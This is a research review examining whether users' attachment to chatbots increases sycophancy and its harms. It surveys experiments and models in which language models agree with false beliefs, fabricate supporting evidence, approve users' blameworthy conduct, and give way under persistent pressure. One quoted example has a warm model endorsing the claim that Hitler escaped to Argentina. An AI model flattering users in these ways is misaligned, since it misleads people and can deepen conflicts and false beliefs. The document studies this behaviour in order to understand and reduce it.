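A chatbot can't observe a user's attachment to it, but it has the text of their conversations and often a stored profile of the user. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested whether this information makes models more agreeable in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They had 38 American students use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks, then gave five models requests for personal advice, with and without each student's history. When the models had a memory profile of the student, agreement rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 did not change significantly. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even with an invented history unrelated to the student, so some of the increase may come from having any long conversation in the model's input.

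The researchers did not select students who were attached to a chatbot, but their results suggest that people who confide more may get more flattery, at least from some models. Attached users may also have chosen a warmer chatbot. The next section covers whether warm models flatter more.

The evidence that attachment increases exposure is mixed. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people with friendlier chatbots felt slightly more comfortable confiding in them. But comfort with confiding was high across all the chatbots, averaging 68 on the 100-point scale, while the other measures of attachment averaged between 42 and 50. People evidently confide in chatbots without being very attached to them. The trial also fixed the length of the conversations, so it could not show whether attached users would choose to talk longer.

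Losing touch with people who disagree could harm a user even if the chatbot flatters no more than average. The man's friend might have mentioned that the brother had just lost his job, which the chatbot couldn't have known. In a three-week experiment, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* found that people who talked to a flattering chatbot became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. The experiment varied flattery but not attachment, so attachment may not have caused the drop in satisfaction.

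These routes can combine. If attachment increased the share of replies that are flattering, the number of replies, and the effect of each flattering reply by a fifth each, the total effect would be about 1.73 times as large (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2). A study that measured only one route would find an increase of just a fifth.

### When flattery or loneliness comes first

Flattery may also cause attachment. When people in the same set of experiments could choose between styles of reply, most preferred the flattering one because it made them feel most understood, not because of its advice. Feeling understood is itself a sign of attachment. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), a conceptual paper, proposes that a user who keeps receiving praise may start to infer that the chatbot cares, and then return to it for affirmation.

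A chatbot can also flatter the relationship. If the man writes that the chatbot understands him better than his brother did, a flattering chatbot will tend to agree. Dohnány and colleagues say that chatbots can reinforce such beliefs, as well as paranoid ones.

If flattery causes attachment but attachment has no further effect, attached users will still look worse off because they have received more flattery. Making the chatbot less lovable would then do little good unless it also flattered them less. Flattery and attachment could also each increase the other, in which case researchers would need to measure both repeatedly to see which tends to rise first. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) takes this kind of approach to delusional beliefs. Its model separates the chatbot's influence on the user's next messages, the user's influence on the chatbot's, and each side's tendency to repeat itself.

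Loneliness could produce the same pattern even if neither attachment nor flattery caused the other. Dohnány and colleagues note that isolated people tend to have more frequent or longer conversations with chatbots. Isolated people also have fewer friends to correct them. A lonely person might therefore be both attached to a chatbot and misled by it, and be just as misled without the attachment.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
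|---|---|---|
| Attached users get more flattering replies | A question draws more flattery when it comes with an attached user's history than with an equally long history from someone else | Raters who don't know whose history it is find no difference |
| Attached users have more exposure | People whom an experiment has made more attached choose to talk for longer, and the extra hours do extra harm | They talk no longer, or the extra hours make no difference |
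| Each reply has more effect | Identical flattering replies change attached users' minds more | Identical replies have the same effect on everyone |
| Attached users hear less disagreement | Attachment reduces contact with critics, and a friend's second opinion reduces the harm | Attached users consult as many people as before |
| Flattery causes attachment | People become more attached to a flattering chatbot than to an equally friendly but frank one | Both chatbots produce the same attachment |
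| Loneliness causes both attachment and harm | The link disappears among equally lonely people | Attachment that an experiment has produced still increases the harm |

### The regression that tests for amplification

To test whether each reply has more effect on attached users, researchers could show people either flattering or neutral replies about a quarrel, and then ask how sure they are that they were in the right. They would analyse the answers with this equation:

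*Y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁·*S* + *b*₂·*A* + *b*₃·*S*·*A*

*Y* is the person's certainty. *S* is 1 if the replies were flattering and 0 if they were neutral, and *A* is the person's attachment, starting from 0 for none at all. For someone with attachment *A*, the equation predicts a certainty of *b*₀ + *b*₂·*A* after neutral replies and *b*₀ + *b*₁ + *b*₂·*A* + *b*₃·*A* after flattering ones. Subtracting the first from the second gives the effect of flattery on that person:

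*b*₁ + *b*₃·*A*

The coefficient *b*₁ is the effect of flattery on someone with no attachment. The coefficient *b*₂ drops out of the subtraction because it describes how attached people differ even when nobody flatters them. Only *b*₃ describes how the effect of flattery changes with attachment, which statisticians call moderation. If *b*₃ is positive, attachment amplifies flattery, and if it is zero, flattery has the same effect regardless of attachment. It could also be negative, for example if compliments from a familiar chatbot sounded more routine.

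In an invented example, certainty is measured on a scale from 0 to 100. Flattery raises it from 50 to 60 in unattached users and from 65 to 75 in attached users. Flattery adds 10 points in both groups, so *b*₃ is zero, even though the flattered, attached users are the most certain of all. If attached users had gone from 65 to 85, flattery would have had twice the effect on them that it had on unattached users.

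*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports tests of this form, with other characteristics in place of attachment. Flattery made people more convinced that they had been right, and this effect was stronger in people with more favourable attitudes to AI (*b*₃ = 0.31). This was the only such interaction that remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. However, a favourable attitude to AI is not the same as attachment, since many people think highly of a technology without being fond of it.

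Even a positive *b*₃ for attachment would need careful interpretation. Everyone in the study must receive the same amount of flattery, or the coefficient will also reflect differences in the replies. Researchers need to measure attachment beforehand, since flattery may increase it. And unless they have produced the attachment experimentally, loneliness could explain the result. To account for this, the equation needs both a term for loneliness, which allows for lonely people being more certain in general, and a term for loneliness multiplied by flattery, which allows for flattery having more effect on them.

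Attachment might also amplify everything a chatbot tells someone, including the truth. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) had 120 people chat for about 15 minutes with a sociable chatbot called Drew, which made a false health claim, for instance that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Either Drew, a web page or an "expert" chatbot then corrected the claim. All three corrections worked about equally well on average. But when Drew made the correction, people who had disclosed more to Drew changed their minds more (a correlation of 0.38). There was no such link when the web page or the expert chatbot made it.

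The groups had only 40 people each, and Sen and Lee measured closeness instead of assigning it, so the finding needs to be replicated. If it holds, a frank chatbot could do more good for the users closest to it. To tell whether attachment amplifies flattery in particular, an experiment would need a third group whose chatbot disagrees with them.

### How flattery can mislead a perfect reasoner

Two mathematical models from 2026 do not include attachment, yet flattery still misleads the user in both. Each model assumes that the user reasons by Bayes' rule, which means raising the probability of a belief when new evidence would be more likely if the belief were true than if it were false.

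Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user who wonders whether vaccines are safe. In the simulation they are safe, but the user starts out undecided, at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so seven times in ten.
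2. The chatbot finds two pieces of news, each of which has a probability of 3/5 of pointing towards the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one item. With probability π it flatters her, by reporting whatever would best support the opinion she has just stated, even if that means making something up. Otherwise it picks one of the two items at random and reports it accurately.
4. The user updates her belief, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

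The chatbot has no position of its own and supports whatever the user said last. This shifts her belief a little toward that opinion, which makes her more likely to express it again, and the chatbot supports it again.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of π and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. The rate was significantly higher when the chatbot flattered her in one reply out of ten, and it reached half when the chatbot always flattered her, because her first remark then decided the outcome. A chatbot that made things up at random, regardless of her opinion, misled her less often at every level of π above zero.

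The researchers then tested two remedies. The first was a chatbot that could report only true items but could still choose which ones. It caused fewer delusional spirals, but the rate still rose with π. The second was a user who knows that the chatbot may be flattering her and tries to estimate how often. She did much better, but was still misled more often than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of the replies were flattery. Above that level she spiralled less, because constant agreement was easy to notice. Some risk remained even with both remedies in place, and the truthful flatterer misled the informed user more often than the one that made things up, probably because selective truths are harder to detect.

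Chandra and colleagues go too far in treating the ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well real people could resist. Their user has no source of information except the chatbot and cannot decide to ignore it, so a stubborn person with a good family doctor might do better. The model does show that a spiral requires neither affection nor poor reasoning. Attachment could still make a spiral more likely by keeping a person as trusting as the modeled user who assumes that every reply is impartial.

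Later models extend this one. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) describes a loop strengthened by both the assistant's flattery and the validation of the user's ego. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) summarises another loop, in which the chatbot flatters more as the user becomes more satisfied, which speeds up the spiral. Attachment might affect either ego validation or user satisfaction, but testing this would require measurements in people.

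#### The rule-discovery experiment

In the other 2026 model, from *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, flattery is a biased choice of examples. A user sees some data and guesses the pattern behind it. A flattering chatbot then supplies examples that would be typical if the guess were true, and the user mistakes them for examples from the real world. An unbiased chatbot would ignore the guess and supply examples that do come from the real world, so the user would gradually approach the truth.

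For any hypothesis *h*, the average belief across many such users after the next example, *d*₁, is

average of *p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) = *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

which is exactly where they started. The users' guesses follow their current beliefs, and the chatbot's examples follow their guesses. So the examples arrive, on average, just as often as the users already expected, and contain no news about the world. Each individual user nevertheless sees one example after another that fits their own guess, and becomes steadily more confident in it.

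The researchers tested this on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to find the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, though most people think of something like "increases by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence. Between rounds, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 gave them a new sequence that fitted the rule. Depending on the group, the researchers told the chatbot to give sequences that confirmed the guess (8, 10, 12), give sequences that contradicted it (2, 8, 14), use a fixed list of random even numbers, or be enthusiastic and validating. A fifth group got the chatbot with no special instructions on choosing sequences.

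| Chatbot's instructions | Found the rule | Change in confidence, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Be enthusiastic and validating | 11.8% | not stated |
| Confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot thus had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Random numbers worked far better because they soon ruled out the narrow guesses, but more people in that group dropped out before giving a final rating. Confirming guesses rather than contradicting them made no statistically significant difference to discovery, but it made a large difference to confidence.

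The group that got enthusiastic validation found the rule no less often than the group with the ordinary chatbot. This fits the political experiments, in which one-sided facts, not validation, changed people's attitudes. The puzzle took about five minutes and nobody had a stake in the answer, so it is weak evidence about quarrels between brothers. But it shows that a chatbot can mislead people through its choice of examples, without warmth or praise.

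### Trust and exposure can replace each other

In both models, the user mistakes the chatbot's replies for impartial evidence. A small worked example with invented numbers shows how much this mistake depends on trust.

The man thinks there is a 20% chance that his brother cheated him, and he tells a chatbot that he did. An impartial adviser would agree with a true accusation 80% of the time and with a false one 30% of the time. This chatbot always agrees, so its agreement gives him no evidence, and his estimate should stay at 20%.

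If he trusts the chatbot fully, he treats each agreement as 0.80/0.30, or 2.67, times as likely if the accusation is true as if it is false. His starting odds are 0.20 to 0.80, or 0.25. After five agreements, his odds are 0.25 × 2.67⁵, or about 34, which is a 0.97 probability that the accusation is true.

Now suppose he thinks each reply has a 50% chance of being flattery. He would expect agreement 90% of the time if the accusation is true (half of 100% plus half of 80%), and 65% of the time if it is false. Each agreement multiplies his odds by only 1.38. Five agreements raise his probability that the accusation is true to 0.56, and he needs fifteen to reach 0.97. If he suspected that nine replies in ten were flattery, he would need more than ninety to reach 0.97.

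A user who reasons in this way ends up with the same belief after fifteen replies that he partly trusts as after five that he fully trusts. An attached user could therefore end up with a false belief either because he trusts the chatbot more or because he talks to it more. Researchers can tell which only if they know how many replies he received.

More exposure makes up for less trust only as long as the user doesn't grow more suspicious. Suppose instead that he gives even odds to two possibilities, that this chatbot always flatters or that it never does. Unbroken agreement then gradually convinces him that it is a flatterer:

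| Agreements so far | Trusts every reply | Thinks half of all replies are flattery | Thinks this chatbot may be a pure flatterer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 15 | above 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.21 |

Real users seem to learn less readily than that. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an assistant with a helpful record was more persuasive than one with an unhelpful record only when participants received feedback on its answers. A man who asks whether he was right to cut off his brother may never get feedback, especially if he has stopped talking to the people who could give it.

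### Does attachment raise trust?

The example assumes that an attached user trusts the chatbot more, but people can be fond of someone without believing them, just as many people love a relative but would never take that relative's investment advice.

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 Americans which of two countries had the larger population, then showed them an answer supposedly from ChatGPT and let them change their own. The answers actually came from earlier participants and were right only 62% of the time. Dohnány and colleagues cite this study as evidence that seeing a chatbot as intelligent makes people easier to sway. But people who credited ChatGPT with feelings took its advice slightly less often, as did frequent users of social AI apps such as Replika, who are perhaps the most likely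 to be attached to a chatbot.

People who thought ChatGPT might be conscious said they trusted it more in general, but they were no more likely to follow its advice. Researchers who rely on a trust questionnaire could therefore conclude that attachment makes people easier to sway when it has no such effect on their behaviour.

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, found something similar with 407 people in Britain. An assistant argued against an expert panel's budget for flood defences in a fictional city. A warm manner, with compliments and emojis, did not increase trust, and by itself made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale. People who trusted the assistant's competence moved further from the experts' view, while people with more emotional trust in it moved less. The researchers measured trust after the decision, so the decision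 may have affected trust rather than the reverse.

Warmth can even make flattery less believable. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025), 224 people discussed driverless cars with a chatbot that either adopted their opinion or stayed balanced, and either complimented them or kept a neutral tone. Compliments gave people a stronger sense of being with somebody, which was associated with more trust. But adopting their opinion made the chatbot seem less authentic if it also complimented them, and more authentic if its tone was neutral. Anthis and colleagues also found that women trusted chatbots with companionship behaviours less, while men's trust did not change significantly.

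These studies give little reason to assume that a warm manner makes people trust a chatbot more, and some reason to think that a flattering chatbot is more persuasive when it seems neutral. But the participants only had a brief exchange with a chatbot or read conversations that a language model had written, and the topics were mostly impersonal. Colombatto and colleagues point out that a chatbot's apparent capacity for emotion may matter more when people want advice about relationships or mental health. People who wouldn't ask a chatbot a factual question might still believe what it says about someone in their family.

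## Whether warm, human-like models flatter more

Attached users may get more flattery because they chose a warmer chatbot, or because their chatbot has a long record of what they have told it. Both explanations concern what the model writes, so researchers can test them without recruiting attached users.

### Training five models to sound warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) made warmer versions of five models: GPT-4o, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B and two sizes of Llama-3.1. They took 1,617 real, publicly shared ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies with more empathy, validation and informal wording, under instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then fine-tuned the five models, training each a little further on the rewritten conversations.

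Both versions of each model answered four standard sets of questions with known answers. The warm models made more errors on every set: 8.6 percentage points more on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, or about 60% relative to the original models' error rates, which ranged from 4% to 35%. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which must describe particular models and kinds of message, since the averages are lower.

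According to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, researchers asked two versions of a model whether Adolf Hitler had escaped to Argentina in 1945. The original version answered that he had killed himself in Berlin. The warm version began "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and cited declassified American documents to support the claim that he had escaped.

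That answer is wrong, but it isn't clearly flattery, because the user hadn't said what they believed. To measure flattery, the researchers added a false belief to each question, for example by asking for the capital of France and adding "I think the answer is London." Warm models then made 11 points more errors than the originals. They made about 7 points more when the user stated no belief, so only about 4 of the 11 points reflect a greater willingness to agree, and the rest reflect general inaccuracy.

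These were factual questions, whereas people attached to a chatbot are more likely to ask it about their own lives. Ibrahim and colleagues report early evidence that warm models also affirm users too readily when giving personal advice, but this comes from a side analysis.

### Sadness, closeness and deference

The researchers also added sentences in which the user expressed a feeling, described their relationship with the chatbot, or said how much was at stake. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals in each case.

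| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models, in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| How much was at stake | 7.4 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Any remark about the relationship | 6.6 |
| Admiration or deference towards the chatbot | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness widened the gap by 60%. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), described the gap as nearly doubling because it used a lower baseline of 6.8 points.

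Users who said they felt close to the chatbot did not receive more errors from the warm models, and those who said they looked up to it received fewer. This suggests that warm models don't give worse answers to people who sound attached. But one sentence about closeness before a trivia question is a poor substitute for a year of conversations. Attachment could also matter indirectly, because people who are attached in Bowlby's sense turn to the chatbot when they are upset, and the warm models did worst when users expressed sadness.

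### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways that have nothing to do with tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations.

The warm models scored about as well as the originals on general knowledge and school mathematics, so a general loss of ability probably doesn't explain their extra errors. The exception was the smallest Llama, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before, which suggests that the training didn't weaken their safeguards. Their replies were shorter, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

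In the most informative control, the researchers rewrote the same conversations in a cold style, direct and emotionally neutral, and fine-tuned Qwen, the larger Llama and GPT-4o on them. (The preprint had left GPT-4o out of this test.) The change in errors ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. If the conversations or the fine-tuning had caused the warm models' extra errors, the cold models should have made more errors too. However, the cold replies were also more concise, so the two sets of training data differed in more than warmth.

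The researchers also instructed the same three original models to be warm, without any further training. Errors increased again, though by less and not as consistently. Accuracy fell most when the user stated a false belief, by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama. The steering vector that Kirk and colleagues used, a third way to make a model friendlier, also raised scores on sycophancy tests. The link between warmth and flattery therefore doesn't depend on one technique.

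### The case against blaming warmth

None of these controls included a model trained on the original ChatGPT replies with their tone unchanged. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) added this comparison. They took 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three small models on the original replies, on warm versions, or on versions whose tone suited the subject. Training on the original replies did about as much damage as training on the warm ones, or more. Llama's accuracy on common misconceptions, for example, fell by 9 points with either. Shi and colleagues mostly blame the mismatch between chatty training data and exam-style tests.

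This objection is strong for small models but weaker for large ones. If chatty data were the main problem, the cold versions of the larger models should have become less accurate, but they mostly did not. Shi and colleagues used models with only about 8 billion parameters and trained them on about ten times as many conversations. Their test of flattery also left little room for a model to get worse, since all three models gave the flattering answer more than 93% of the time before this training. Training large models on the unaltered replies would help settle the question.

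Some of Shi and colleagues' own results suggest that models are less honest when they are warm in every reply. In a second experiment, they used training examples that resembled the tests, and made the replies either uniformly warm or warm only where that suited the task. They then tested whether the models, under pressure, would contradict what they had said without it. The uniformly warm version of each model scored 7 to 29 points lower on honesty than the version with a varied tone.

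Shi and colleagues also found that emotional messages made models slightly less likely to flatter, whereas the Oxford result on sadness would suggest the opposite. Most of these changes were under 3 points, and the two teams worded their messages differently. The sadness result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

### Whether a warm model has to flatter

People often soften the truth to spare someone's feelings, and language models learn from what people write. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this is one reason making a model warmer also makes it less accurate. Developers may also create this link by accident when they decide what counts as warmth.

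Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this at Meta. They had a Claude model write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning flattery. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views", and those for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections even when the user was wrong on the facts. The researchers then trained a small Llama model many times, each time with an AI judge applying one set of criteria. When the criteria favoured a value, the model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases on average, compared with 36.9% when they favoured its opposite. The gap for supportiveness was 6 percentage points. The team had picked these 20 values as likely to have this effect. Among 20 random values, some raised the rate and others lowered it. The experiment shows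 how training a model on such values can increase flattery, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in commercial training.

The same team checked whether human ratings reward flattery, which is the usual explanation for why training produces it. In three collections of ratings, raters preferred the more agreeable reply somewhat more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 points. Much of this preference came from cases where the user was right. These results fit the small differences Cheng and colleagues found, and they make it less convincing that models flatter simply because raters like flattery.

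The models in the Oxford study all date from 2024. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. A simulated user sent each model five messages, pressing for agreement or sharing something painful. The researchers scored flattery separately from empathy so that models wouldn't lose marks for acknowledging someone's hurt.

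With ordinary instructions, the models flattered the user in 26% to 64% of the conversations meant to provoke flattery, and all except Grok 4.6 rarely failed on empathy. When the researchers told the models to put accuracy first, flattery fell by 24 to 57 percentage points, but the models became colder. Gemini's failure rate on empathy, for example, rose from 5.5% to 42% of the relevant conversations. The trade-off between warmth and honesty therefore still exists in 2026 models, at least when developers prioritize only one of them.

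A third set of instructions called for firm judgement and proportionate warmth. It cut flattery by about half or more in all four models tested, to 8% for GPT-6 Astra, and made none of them colder. Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned these instructions to their own scoring rules, so the instructions may work less well elsewhere. But the results show that a model can stay warm while flattering much less.

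Two other results suggest the same. The method in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) made every model in the study both warmer and safer, with a modest loss of general knowledge, whereas generic warmth training made models less safe. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models by release date and found no substantial trend towards more flattery. Kirk and colleagues found that models became steadily more relationship-seeking between 2023 and 2025, so if friendliness always brought flattery, flattery should have risen too. These last two studies used different models and measures, so comparing them provides only weak evidence.

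### Memory and personal details

A chatbot's memory, unlike its manner, differs from user to user. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, three models became more agreeable when given memory profiles that summarised what each student had told the chatbot. The full conversations raised agreement in the same models much less, by 2% for Claude Sonnet 4, 4% for GPT 4.1 Mini and 12% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers suggest that the instruction to personalise, which accompanied each profile, may have mattered more than the personal details.

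The researchers also tested whether models slant political explanations towards the user's views. Giving the model the student's conversations made no difference by itself. Explanations moved closer to the student's politics only when the model had correctly inferred them.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger test with 14 models and 3,298 messages from invented users, and counted only inappropriate agreement. Placing a paragraph about the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A paragraph about somebody else made little difference.

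Length alone did not increase flattery in this test. A long run of questions about mathematics, science and coding lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.5 points, while an equally long personal conversation raised it by about 2 points, even when the conversation came from a different user. Jain and colleagues had found that some models became more agreeable after any long conversation, so the effect of length may depend on the model. In both studies, a short description of the user had the largest effect on most models.

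### How users push models towards agreement

Long conversations also give users more chances to argue. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who was mistaken, persistent and never persuaded. This simulated user challenged each tested model for up to 25 turns, and the conversation ended early if the tested model asserted the user's false belief as its own view. The false beliefs included factual errors and stereotypes about groups of people.

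| Model | Factual error: gave way by turn 5 | By turn 25 | Stereotype: gave way by turn 5 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

Short tests miss many failures. But these percentages can only rise as a conversation goes on, so the rise does not show that models become more likely to give way in later turns. Claude Sonnet 5 gave way on 42 of the 100 factual errors in the first five turns and on only 4 in the last ten. Also, few real users would argue about one fact for 25 turns.

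The model's position weakened in 44% of the turns that used an emotional appeal, compared with 20% to 26% of those that used logic, credibility or plain disagreement. The simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have turned to emotion when the model was already wavering. When models gave in, their written reasoning still contained the correct answer in 50% to 89% of the cases where Tang and colleagues could read it, so ignorance was usually not the reason.

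Arguments from personal experience may be especially effective at changing a model's position. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), models changed sides more often over ten turns of objections, and more often still when the objections drew heavily on the user's own experience. Users can also discourage models from disagreeing in the first place. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test, models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% from those who seemed open to it.

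Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million real conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. A Claude model judged the replies sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In relationship conversations, Claude often agreed that the other person was at fault after hearing only one side, or helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

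Claude flattered users in 18% of conversations where they pushed back against what it had said, and in 9% where they did not. Users pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with 15% elsewhere. Anthropic offers this as part of the reason Claude flattered users more often about relationships, but it can explain only a small part of the difference. At the average rates, pushback in 21% of relationship conversations would produce flattery in about 11% of them, not the 25% observed. Something else about relationship questions must matter more, perhaps that Claude hears one side of a story it cannot check.

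Anthropic used these patterns to train later models, and Claude Opus 4.7 flattered users about half as often as Opus 4.6 in a stress test on relationship conversations. Other things also changed between the two models, so the new training may not explain the whole drop. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, using its own model as the grader. It did not measure how attached people were to Claude, so we can't tell from its figures whether attached users push back more, or get more flattery when they do.

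## Whether the same flattery has more effect on users who feel close to the chatbot

The same replies might influence attached users more than other users. Dohnány and colleagues think a social and emotional relationship with a chatbot may do more than anything else to stop a user judging its replies dispassionately. No experiment has yet tested this with people who have an established bond with a chatbot. The closest experiments vary something related to closeness, such as the chatbot's tone.

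### What one flattering exchange does to a quarrel

The most direct tests are in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Myra Cheng and five co-authors (*Science*, March 2026). The team first measured how often 11 models approved of something a user had done or planned to do. The models did so "49% more often than humans", a gap of 49 percentage points. On open requests for advice, the models approved in about 87% of the replies that took a clear side, more than double the 39% for people.

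These figures leave out replies that took no clear side, which made up between 57% and 86% of each model's answers to the advice requests, according to the 2025 preprint. Across all replies, GPT-5 explicitly approved in 39% of cases and people in 12%, but two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, approved about as often as people did. Most models therefore approve more often than people, but the size of the gap depends on whether non-committal replies are counted.

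The models also approved of the poster in 51% of the Reddit conflicts where voters had found the poster at fault. A third set of prompts described potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto work and submitting it. Among replies that took a side, the models approved 47% of the time on average, ranging from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek. The researchers had no human replies to compare with these.

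They then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 Americans. In the first two, studies 2a and 2b, participants imagined themselves as the narrator in one of four conflicts from Reddit. In one, the narrator announces that his wife is six weeks pregnant during a family Christmas at the home of a sister-in-law who had miscarried three weeks earlier. Reddit's voters had blamed the narrator in all four, but participants did not know this. Each participant read one AI-written reply telling them they were either in the right or in the wrong. They then wrote a message to the other person and rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour.

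In study 3, participants discussed a real conflict from their past with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat the user's behaviour either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as the opposite, and to be polite and empathetic in both cases. They also gave the same conversations to the ordinary versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5, which approved of users about as often as the flattering chatbot did, so the flattery was roughly what participants would have got in everyday use.

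| Study | What participants did | Conviction of being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a (804 people) | Read a reply about an imagined conflict, in a neutral or friendly tone | +2.07 (62%) | −1.34 (28%) |
| 2b (801 people) | Read a reply about an imagined conflict, supposedly from an AI or a person | +1.55 (43%) | −1.04 (21%) |
| 3 (800 people) | Discussed a real conflict with a chatbot | +1.03 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

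The table shows the differences between the flattered and criticised groups, in points on a seven-point scale. All were statistically significant. In their messages to the other person, 75% of the criticised participants apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the flattered ones. Flattered participants also rated the replies higher, trusted the chatbot more, and in studies 2a and 3 were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

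The flattering chatbot may have had this effect partly because it rarely suggested considering the other person's point of view. In the live conversations, it did so in fewer than 10% of its messages, much less often than the critical chatbot.

These experiments had no neutral group because people often took neutral replies as approval. The differences therefore combine the effect of flattery with the effect of criticism. A separate study, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), compared how an ordinary chatbot and one designed to be objective discussed users' opinions. People became less confident in 13.9% of the discussions with the objective chatbot and 3.6% of those with the ordinary one. They also felt that the objective chatbot respected them less. An ordinary chatbot seems to leave most people's confidence intact, even when nobody has instructed it to flatter them.

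The effects were also much smaller in the live study than in the imagined conflicts. People probably hold firmer views about their own conflicts than about a stranger's. Since people attached to a chatbot mostly talk to it about their own lives, the live study is the better guide to how much flattery might influence them.

### When the chatbot sounds like a close friend

In study 2a, the researchers also tested whether a friendly tone makes flattery more effective. They had GPT-4o rewrite both the flattering and the critical replies to sound like a close friend, with phrases such as "Hey there" and "I'm here for you", while keeping the content the same. They could then run the moderation regression with friendly tone in place of attachment.

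The preprint gives the results for every outcome. The last column is the interaction coefficient, which shows whether flattery had a different effect when the tone was friendly.

| Outcome | Effect of flattery, neutral tone | Effect of flattery, friendly tone | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction of being right | +2.07 | +2.00 | −0.07 (−0.51 to 0.38) |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.55 | −0.21 (−0.65 to 0.22) |
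| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.22 | −0.42 (−0.90 to 0.05) |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +0.47 | +0.09 | −0.38 (−0.84 to 0.07) |
| Trust in the AI's integrity | +0.61 | −0.02 | −0.63 (−1.16 to −0.10) |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.26 | −0.57 (−1.14 to 0.00) |

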